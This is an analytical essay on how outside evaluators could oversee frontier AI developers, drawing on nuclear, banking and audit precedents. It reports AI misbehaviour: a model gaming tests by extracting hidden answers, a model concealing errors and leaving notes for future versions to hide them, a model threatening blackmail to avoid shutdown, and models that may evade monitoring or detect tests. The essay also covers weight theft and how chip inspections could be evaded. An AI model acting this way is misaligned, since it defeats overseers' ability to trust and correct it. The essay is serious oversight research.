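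Adding people would help, but an evaluator's team of any size can be misled if it depends on what the company chooses to send. JPMorgan had 65 examiners on site in the year it lost about $6 billion on trades made by a London trader nicknamed the "London Whale." A Senate investigation found that the bank had left key data on the portfolio behind those trades out of its regular reports to the OCC.

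Small teams have done best on narrow questions. Two people found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, and fewer than three full-time staff found that Anthropic's public report had understated its acceleration. Six people at Anthropic could test perhaps a dozen important claims a year with similar care. They could not responsibly tell the public that nothing else was wrong, and their report would be more useful if it listed the parts of the company they had not examined.

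## Whether AI risk can be measured and checked against a standard

An evaluator who works inside an AI developer needs something to measure and a standard for judging the result. Nuclear inspectors measure plutonium in kilograms, and financial auditors check a balance sheet against accounting rules. For AI, the candidates for measurement are the model weights, the chips and training compute that produce them, and the model's abilities and behaviour. Inspectors could count chips fairly well, but they would most like to know what a model can do and whether it will misbehave, and nobody can measure either with much confidence.

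### Why stock-taking fails for model weights

Model weights seem the closest match for plutonium, because whoever has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. But inspectors can detect plutonium theft by taking stock only because theft reduces the amount left. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so counting the developer's copies would not reveal the theft.

The theft can also be quick. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive or can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. Shavit (2023) pointed out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that people can then copy the weights undetectably, and that they need far less specialised hardware to run the model than the developer needed to train it.

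Inspectors could instead monitor the data leaving the servers that hold the weights. If a company allowed those servers to send out only 10 gigabytes a day, copying the file would take 200 days, which leaves time to notice. That limit would be hard to apply to servers that answer millions of customers. Inspectors could also compare digital fingerprints, short codes computed from a file, to confirm that two copies of a model are identical. But they would still not know how many copies exist, so they could never conclude, as the IAEA does about plutonium, that everything a company declared is still where it should be.

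### What counting chips would catch

Chips are physical objects, only a few companies can make the best ones, and a frontier training run needs a great many of them. Take a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is large by the standards of 2025, on chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. With 100,000 chips, it takes

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.

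A company would struggle to hide that many chips for five months, since they would draw well over 100 megawatts. It could hide 1,000 chips much more easily. In a year, those would deliver

1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

At that rate, the large run would take almost 40 years, so counting chips would probably catch a secret attempt to train a model at the frontier. But the smaller total still exceeds the 10²⁵ operations at which Anthropic's proposed rules would start to apply, and the 1,000 chips would pass the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed limit of 10²⁴ in about a month. Developers also keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same number of operations, so any fixed limit becomes less protective each year.

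Shavit proposed one of the earliest detailed systems for checking how companies use their chips. It would work roughly like this:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and check that the declared runs would really have produced the snapshots.
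4. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

The sample in step 3 can be small. If a company with 100,000 listed chips used 1% of them for a forbidden run, inspectors who examined 299 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if the company used 1,000 unlisted chips instead, inspectors could examine all 100,000 listed chips and find nothing. IAEA inspectors had the same problem in Iraq. Shavit acknowledged that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to find them all. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips because rogue data centres appear difficult to detect.

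Even the listed chips leave a margin of error. Inspectors can measure how much electricity a data centre uses, but they have to estimate how many useful operations it got from that electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the RAND report on checking how states use AI chips, notes that training runs commonly achieve around 50% of a chip's theoretical maximum. If that maximum is 10¹⁵ operations a second, the chips in the example run at 40%. The company's engineers could quietly raise this to 50%, and the same 100,000 chips would then deliver 6.25 × 10²⁶ operations in 145 days. The extra 1.25 × 10²⁶ is about ten times what the 1,000 hidden chips could produce in a year.

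Inspectors could guard against cheating by assuming that every company is highly efficient, but an honest, less efficient company could not then account for operations it never performed. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best efficiency achieved in practice and helping the company reach it, possibly for a fee, since the help would save the company money. They also expect cheats to get around chips' security features and attached monitoring devices until researchers make substantial progress. Interviews and whistleblower protection could start much sooner, though a company with loyal staff might still avoid detection.

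The bigger limitation is that inspectors cannot tell what a model is for by counting chips. Shavit noted that training a helpful model takes the same hardware as training a criminal one, and that at most the code and data differ. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the institute's draft, avoids the problem by forbidding large training runs whatever their purpose. It suggests restricting the connections between chips so that inspectors can tell a data centre that runs existing models from one that trains new ones. Compute is therefore a reasonable equivalent of plutonium for a treaty that limits training. Measuring it is much less useful to an evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI, who already knows that the company is training large models and wants to know whether they are dangerous.

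### Measuring what a model can do

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, by estimating its time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. According to METR's January 2026 update, its collection had 228 software tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of them. It exploited bugs in the test or used methods that the task did not allow, and METR detected more of this than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored such attempts:

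| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

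Plutonium accounts are also imprecise, as the reprocessing plant showed, but inspectors know roughly how large the error is and what causes it, and better instruments reduce it. Much of the spread in METR's results comes from a disagreement about what METR was measuring. A model that finds the hidden answer has not done the programming task honestly, but it may have shown the skill that would worry a security team.

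METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. That was a sensible judgement, but an evaluator that relies on the company's figures when its own measurement fails is no longer giving the public a fully independent result.

Misbehaviour is even harder to interpret. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat, and OpenAI shared incidents in which the model concealed misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring, because a company that catches open misbehaviour would probably also catch something worse. It said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A lower misbehaviour score could therefore mean that a model behaves better or that it hides misbehaviour better, and METR thinks no test before release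 can determine which. To find out, an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

AI risk is also harder to measure when models can tell they are being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported evaluation awareness rates of 1–2% for a model from early 2025 and 20.6% for an experimental one.

### How much evaluators trust their own tests

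Evaluators acknowledge these limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results reveal much about a model beyond the settings in which it was tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that results become less reliable when evaluators test groups of agents rather than one model. Developers also accept some of these limits. In September, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

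Tests can also make a model look more useful than it is. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* (Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, led by a group at Princeton) warns that a laboratory result may not carry over to people's work. It cites a trial in which METR decided at random, for each task, whether programmers could use AI tools. The tools, which dated from early 2025, made the programmers slower, contrary to expectations.

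Other tests have made models look more dangerous. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute found that many studies of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, relied on anecdotes and had no hypothesis or control condition. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes, as an example, an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to blackmail a user who planned to shut it down. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and removed the model's alternatives until it happened. They defended this as a way to find out what a model might do under pressure. The experiment does show that, but it doesn't show how often a model would do the same in ordinary use, which a regulator would need to know.

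The tests are still useful. Mallen thinks they have produced fairly strong evidence that current models, when they game a task, are not pursuing some longer-term goal beyond it. Conrad Stosz of Transluce considers evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about safety. An evaluator can also learn a lot from comparing two versions of a model on the same test, even if the score is hard to interpret. But a regulator could not responsibly set a limit of, say, 20 hours on a model's time horizon and expect METR to enforce it, because GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed or failed depending on the scoring rule.

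### Rules for testing, but none for the result

An accountant who doubts a sales figure can check it against the rule for recording sales, but METR had to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with the threshold for "Critical" self-improvement in OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. Even the audits that Illinois will require rely heavily on the developer's framework.

Standards for evaluation exist, including AEF-1. In July 2026, an international network of government AI institutes published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which advises on how to choose and run automated tests (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). A post from Canada's industry department (ISED), *What information should AI evaluators share?*, proposes general principles for reporting the results.

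These documents are useful, but they resemble auditing standards, which cover how auditors gather evidence and report on it. AI has no counterpart to accounting rules, which determine whether a company's figures are right. An evaluator could follow all the advice on testing, find that a model took a forbidden action in one task out of 10,000, report this clearly, and still have no basis for calling the result good or bad.

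Filling the gap requires three decisions: which harms count, how often society will tolerate them, and what evidence shows that a model is below that rate. Aviation regulators have an answer to each. Legislators could make the first two decisions for AI now, because those depend on values as much as on science, and evaluators have no special authority to make them. The third has to wait for better tests. Baker and colleagues make a similar distinction in their work on treaties, where inspectors might prove that a model scored below a limit, but someone would still have to show that the limit addresses the danger.

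### Testing one claim at a time

Apollo Research avoids asking whether a model is safe. It takes specific claims and looks for evidence that would confirm or refute them. At OpenAI, it will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert work by a model against its developers' intentions. Mowshowitz quotes the list. Each claim suggests the evidence that could disprove it, and also what an evaluator might miss:

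| Claim | What would disprove it | What an evaluator could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training tasks that rewarded a model for deceiving its overseers | A slight encouragement spread over hundreds of tasks |
| Strong tests do not produce subversion | A test in which the model attempts it | Behaviour that appears only outside tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | A recorded attempt | Attempts that the monitoring did not catch |
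| OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion | A known example that the monitoring overlooks | A kind of reasoning that nobody thought to try |

This improves on a general verdict, because a claim of this kind can turn out to be false. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had left instructions during training advising its future versions to hide errors from users. This approach also differs slightly from how OpenAI has described outside assessments. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025), the company wrote that these assessments "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about safety. An evaluator who sets out only to confirm a claim may stop investigating too soon.

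The claim about detection supports the claim about internal use. Suppose that OpenAI's records showed no attempt at subversion in 30 million internal tasks, and that every task carried the same small risk. An evaluator could then be 95% confident that the true rate was below

3 ÷ 30 million = 1 in 10 million.

If three attempts were expected on average, the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. If the monitoring catches only half of all attempts, the evaluator can rule out only rates above 1 in 5 million. If the model has learned to evade this particular monitoring, the 30 million clean records are almost no evidence that attempts are rare.

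For that reason, Apollo Research wants evaluators to look at a model before it has finished training. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that a scheming model can escape detection only if it is careful about when it misbehaves and its reasoning is too obscure to reveal what it would do in other situations. Earlier versions of the model may be worse at hiding their scheming, so evaluators could begin by testing those. With more access, they could inspect the training data and the tasks for which the developer rewarded the model, and review how staff reacted when something went wrong.

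That review of staff decisions is the most original part of the proposal. A developer might notice alarming reasoning, train the model on more acceptable examples, and repeat this each time the problem returns. Each repair is reasonable, but after many repairs the model may have learned to write acceptable reasoning without changing its aims. Apollo Research admits that nobody yet knows how much correction of this kind is too much. It also concedes that how to test for scheming is unclear, even with perfect access, because nobody has seen a model scheme in this sense outside experiments. Detailed records would help, but the evaluator would again have no standard to compare them with.

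An assessment during training should at least cause the developer little delay, because evaluators can study the training run while it continues. Tests of a finished model can delay its release.

Checking a list of claims can miss problems that the list leaves out. UA.News reports that Apollo Research's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI could pass on all four claims and still have poor security for its model weights. Financial auditors also test individual claims, but accounting rules determine which claims a company must make in its accounts. An AI standard could begin with a required list of claims, which would be easier to agree on than a single measure of danger.

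### What would settle the matter

A good reply from people who want to copy bank examination is that examiners grade a bank's managers without any single measure of how well they handle risk. Similarly, an evaluator who doesn't know the probability of a catastrophe can still notice that nobody reads a monitoring system's alerts.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison hurts Anthropic, which has used it. He points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have "decades of examined process" behind them. That history lets supervisors check their own judgement. About 500 American banks failed between 2008 and 2013, so supervisors could see whether banks with poor grades had failed more often than the rest. A similar check would be hard for AI because there are only a handful of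 frontier developers and nobody wants a series of AI catastrophes to learn from.

Evaluators can test themselves on smaller, planted problems. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only prompt the model, failed. This is good evidence for giving evaluators access to weights and training data, but a planted aim is probably easier to find than one that develops by accident, because somebody already knew how to put it there.

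A harder test would use forecasts. Before a developer gave its staff a new model, two separate teams of evaluators would write down how often they expected certain kinds of misbehaviour, such as agents entering systems without permission. Six months later, they would compare the forecasts with the company's records. If the teams agreed with each other and came within, say, a factor of two of the recorded rates for several successively more capable models, legislators could reasonably write limits based on such measurements. If the teams kept disagreeing or their forecasts kept being wrong, legislators would do better to rely on things that inspectors can already verify, such as the amount of training compute, whether the monitoring was on, and how long a company waited before it gave a model more freedom.

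Good forecasts would still not settle the question for a model that can deceive the monitoring, because its misbehaviour would also be missing from the records used to check them. Evaluators would have to show that they can reliably find hidden aims in models at least as capable as those they are judging, including aims that nobody deliberately trained into them.

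## Whether the evaluator can be independent of the company

Better tests would not help the public much if evaluators were afraid to publish the results. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California assemblymember behind the state's new auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." A company can withdraw access even from an evaluator it doesn't pay.

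### Four ties to the company

A company can influence an outside evaluator most obviously by paying it, but also by choosing it, controlling what it sees, and blocking publication of its findings. Nuclear inspectors and financial auditors handle these kinds of influence quite differently.

| | Who chooses the outsider | Who pays | Who controls access | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
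| IAEA safeguards inspector | The IAEA, though a state can reject individuals | The IAEA's member states | The state's agreement with the IAEA | Only the IAEA, which keeps the details confidential |
| Resident inspector | The NRC | Mostly the operators, through compulsory fees | Federal regulations | Only the NRC, which normally publishes |
| Bank examiner | The agency | The bank, through compulsory fees at the OCC | Statutes | Only the agency, which keeps most findings secret |
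| Financial auditor | The company's audit committee | The company | The company, but an auditor without enough evidence cannot give a clean opinion | Nobody, once the company files its accounts |
| METR's embedded team | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | METR's donors | Anthropic, under a contract | Anthropic, for limited kinds of material |

The fees a national bank pays its examiner give the bank little influence, because it cannot hire a friendlier examiner after a bad year. METR takes no money for its work at Anthropic, but Anthropic chose it and can decline to renew the arrangement.

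Financial auditors are the least independent in how they are chosen and paid, but securities law partly makes up for this when a company dismisses one. The company must tell investors within four business days and describe any serious disagreements with the auditor from roughly the past two years. The former auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. By contrast, an AI developer can dismiss an evaluator without telling anyone.

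### An experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether these ties matter comes from textile mills in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there that could pollute heavily have had to hire an environmental auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures what comes out of the chimneys and drains, and sends a report to the state's pollution regulator.

An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false readings. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the required samples.

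Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to have this kind of audit. A random draw put 233 of them into a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system changed four things together:

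1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

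Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants in the old system, where the auditors had not been warned that anyone might check their work.

The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particulate matter, the soot and dust in smoke, but repeat checks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the readings from the repeat checks. The auditors seem to have made up numbers that were low enough to pass and too ordinary to attract attention.

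Taking all pollutants together, auditors in the old system falsely reported 28.8% of readings as within the limit. The new system lowered this by 23.4 percentage points, to

28.8% − 23.4% = 5.4%,

a fall of about 80%. Better people did not explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants that had not hired it.

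The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the typical spread of the readings), and nearly all of the drop was in water pollution. Capping the extreme readings from a few plants reduces the fall to between 0.11 and 0.14. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

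The regulator's enforcement habits explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over. Only the worst polluters were likely to face these measures after an honest report, and they were the ones that changed.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. Gujarat adopted much of it in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the plant nor the regulator chooses them, and plants pay a fixed cost.

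### How far the result carries over to AI

The Gujarat experiment cannot show that paying auditors through a common fund works by itself, though people who want AI companies to pay evaluators this way sometimes treat it as proof. It introduced the fund and the other reforms at the same time. Duflo and colleagues think each reform depends on the others. An auditor with a higher fee and no checks could keep the money without doing better work, and one who faced checks but still depended on the plant for next year's work would have a reason to be lenient. Reported pollution did jump when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

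There are also few AI evaluators to assign for any one subject. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could do much the same job, but AI evaluators specialise, so random assignment might send SecureBio's biologists to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents.

The repeat checks are even harder to copy. Two competent teams who sample the same drain should get similar numbers, but METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so heavily on how METR scored cheating that two honest teams could get very different results. A bonus for agreeing with the second team would encourage evaluators to report whatever they expected that team to find.

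Repeat checks would suit plainer facts, such as whether the monitoring was on in a certain data centre in May, or whether a public claim matches the internal document behind it. Suppose that a second team rechecked a random 20% of such findings. An evaluator who had shaded ten of them would face a

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

chance that the second team would look at one or more. That should be enough to discourage most people.

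Nobody has shown that AI evaluators invent results the way Gujarat's auditors did. An evaluator that wants to be invited back is more likely to soften its wording or put off an awkward question. A second team that only rechecked the published findings wouldn't discover what the evaluator had failed to ask, so it would also need to choose some questions of its own.

### Examiners who grew close to banks

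Outside evaluators can become too deferential even when the company does not choose them and cannot dismiss them, as bank examiners have. In 2009, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim of Columbia Business School to examine how its supervisors had performed before the financial crisis.

Beim found that examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors, and that managers watered down findings through consensus and layers of review. Several people told him that supervisors had deferred too much to banks, according to Common Dreams (2014). One supervisor said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the [regulatory] capture set in" (CU Times, 2014). Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees.

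Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 and worked as an examiner inside Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank lacked a proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and says her superiors pressed her to change that finding. The Fed dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded meetings, and journalists published parts of the recordings in September 2014. Some of her colleagues sounded anxious not to offend the bank in those excerpts. The New York Fed strongly denied that it had failed to change since Beim's report.

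Neither source can show how common the problem was, because Beim relied on interviews and the recordings come from one employee, Segarra, who was in dispute with her employer. But Beim's account came from inside the organisation years before Segarra's, and the two are similar enough to take seriously. A bank's profits can also intimidate examiners. At a hearing published as the Senate Banking Committee's *Regulatory Capture* (2015), Senator Sherrod Brown quoted a Fed supervisor as saying of a bank earning $4 billion to $5 billion a quarter that "it is very hard to challenge."

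Dudley told the senators that examiners still had to move to another bank after three to five years, and listed several changes. Examiners' annual reviews now considered whether they spoke up. A committee drawn from across the Federal Reserve now made the important decisions about large banks, and the New York Fed supplied only three of its 16 members. Examiners also compared several banks on the same question more often.

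AI evaluators could copy the last two without waiting for a law. METR has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, so it could compare the two companies where its contracts permit. It could also give the final say on each report to colleagues who don't work alongside the people they are judging. Regular rotation would have a bigger drawback, since an evaluator who leaves after a year takes away hard-won knowledge of how the company works.

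### The revolving door

Brown also mentioned a New York Fed examiner who left for Goldman Sachs and then received confidential information from a former colleague. Most worries about the "revolving door" between regulators and industry concern a less blatant problem, that an examiner may go easy on a company that might offer them a job.

Some studies suggest that evaluators favor companies that may later hire them. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found that credit analysts gave inflated ratings to companies that later hired them. In 2018, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that they later joined.

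Other studies find little harm, or even a benefit, when regulators can move to private jobs. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) traced the careers of American bank regulators. More of them left for private jobs in periods when enforcement was strict, which is hard to explain if banks were rewarding leniency. Banks may have wanted people who understood the rules that were causing them trouble. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 accounting cases. They mostly found that the prospect of a private job was associated with tougher enforcement, although some groups of lawyers showed signs of the opposite.

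These results may differ because a credit analyst or patent examiner judges one particular future employer, whereas a law firm may want a lawyer who has shown they can win cases. AI evaluators seem more like the analysts, because they work in small teams, rely heavily on judgement, and have only a handful of developers to move to.

Staff move between AI developers and the organizations that evaluate them. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Tomek Korbak worked for the UK's AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni for Apollo Research when they led an influential July 2025 paper on monitoring the reasoning of AI models. By 2026 both were at OpenAI, where they helped outside investigators study the Hugging Face incident. A developer that never hired evaluators would have fewer employees who knew what an evaluator needs.

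A general ban on such moves would also shrink a field that is already too small. Evaluators could instead bar staff from assessing a developer with whom they are discussing a job, and require assessors to wait a year before joining a company they assessed. The wait would be costly for assessors, so the evaluator should probably pay for part of it.

### Who pays AI evaluators

METR relies on donations and took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. CNBC (2026) reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

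METR accepts free access to models and computing credits from developers. These are less worrying than fees, because METR cannot pay salaries with them. But tests of agents can take thousands of runs, and a developer that withdrew its credits would make the work slower or more expensive. With $71 million in commitments, METR could afford to buy more of its access as an ordinary customer.

Donations also have problems, because donors can lose interest and some may own shares in AI companies. An evaluator should therefore publish the names of its large donors and any stakes they hold in the developers it assesses.

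Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, Faculty, directly. Faculty is an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic is embedding Faculty staff to test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic says that no settled system for funding such work exists, and that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". That is a fair description of the funding problem, but Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic. In December 2025, the two companies announced a multi-year partnership to help businesses adopt Claude. A firm that wants to sell Claude to its clients has an interest in a favourable report on Claude. American law bans auditors of listed companies from selling those companies many kinds of consulting, for much the same reason.

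Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, the evaluator it chose, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more useful on its own. Turning down that much money is a good sign, but any small evaluator has a reason to stay on friendly terms with a client that may want to buy it.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that financial independence also depends on what happens after an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" A nonprofit with several years of funding cannot answer that question any more easily than a young company looking for its next contract.

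### The evaluators' own conditions

The open letter that AI Evaluator Forum published on 18 September sets five minimum conditions for credible embedded evaluations:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Developers may not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings.
- Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements, with each other and with the company's staff.
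- Evaluators can describe their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak to the board without a filter, and the company can redact only for a limited time and to protect certain critical interests, such as security or customers' data.
- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example by suing them, and evaluators have funding that would survive such a conclusion.
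- Evaluators get the access that a developer gives its own senior risk assessors, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

These are good conditions, and some of their signatories work for evaluators that would have to meet them. Based on the published facts, Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic appears to conflict with the ban on other significant business. The time limit on redactions would also improve on the known terms at Anthropic and OpenAI, since a trade secret about training may be worthless to competitors after 18 months.

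But the letter lets the developer choose its evaluators, and it allows ordinary fees as long as they don't depend on the findings. A company could comply fully and still replace a strict evaluator with a more lenient one when the contract ended. Requiring several evaluators helps, because it is harder to find four lenient organisations than one. The protection against retaliation covers evaluators but not the employees who talk to them.

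### Three dismissals at OpenAI

That omission soon looked important, when OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026. The company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood Research investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In a post reproduced in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say which messages it meant. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he added. He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing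 the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing intellectual property. In a published letter, the three researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, Scripps News reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

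Wang's case was different. She wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to that inbox for her work, and says she could not get the IT department to revoke it afterwards.

OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said its investigation had found a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It did not describe the breach, and said that it generally keeps employment matters private. METR declined to comment.

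Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, and it may have good legal reasons not to explain the decision. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull away from METR. About six weeks later, OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR that was narrower than the one METR had proposed.

Whoever is right, the dispute affects other employees. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. An employee who doesn't know which of Korbak's messages were unacceptable will probably send fewer messages to outsiders. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how its staff may work with outside safety organisations. A company that wanted useful evaluations would do this regardless of its opinion of the people asking.

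### Legal protection for staff who talk

Korbak would have had a much stronger legal position at a nuclear plant. Under 42 U.S.C. 5851, an employer there may not punish an employee for raising a safety concern with the NRC. A dismissed employee can complain to the Department of Labor and has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. An employer in OpenAI's position could not rely on an unspecified breach of trust, because it would have to show an official the evidence.

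Bank employees have similar protection under 12 U.S.C. 1831j when they tell a regulator about a possible violation of law or gross mismanagement. The same statute covers the regulators' own staff, and Segarra sued under it. A federal court dismissed her case in 2014 because the guidance she thought Goldman had ignored was not a law or regulation. A similar statute might not protect employees of AI developers, who will often be reporting that their company ignored its own safety framework.

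The rules for listed companies are less helpful to an employee who talks to an auditor. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report fraud to a federal agency, to Congress, to a supervisor, or to another person "working for the employer" who can investigate it. The list doesn't mention outside auditors. An employee who had told only the auditor would have to argue that the auditor works for the company, which is awkward because an auditor's value depends on being independent of the company.

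California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, has the same gap. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a substantial danger or a violation of that law. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate, but not reports to METR. Most of what an evaluator needs to hear would also not be serious enough to qualify, for instance that a monitoring system produces so many alerts that nobody reads them.

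Legislators could add evaluators to the list. To avoid protecting people who sell secrets, they could limit the protection to evaluators who have signed a confidentiality agreement and to subjects the assessment covers. Until then, developers could write the same protection into their contracts with evaluators.

### Pooled fees, assignment and public money

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool. She told Jefferson Public Radio that AI could otherwise repeat the mistakes of bond ratings before 2008, a fear Hughes shares.

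The sums are manageable. Ten evaluators at each of five developers, at $500,000 a year each including their computing costs, would need

10 × 5 × $500,000 = $25 million a year.

That is about a third of what METR alone raised in six months. A formula fixed in advance would have to set each developer's share, so that no company could cut its contribution after a bad report.

If developers still picked their own evaluators, however, they could use the pool's money to hire lenient ones. To prevent this, Gujarat assigned auditors to plants at random, and it kept doing so when it made the system permanent, even though the plants went back to paying for their audits. For AI, too, assigning evaluators is probably more important than pooling the money.

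A third body could keep a list of teams qualified for each subject and assign one, at random if several were qualified. The developer could object for a stated reason, such as a team member's ties to a competitor. Assignments should be long. Duflo and colleagues suggest more than a year when an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an evaluator surely would with an AI developer. Companies would dislike showing their secrets to people they had not picked, but banks have done so for more than a century.

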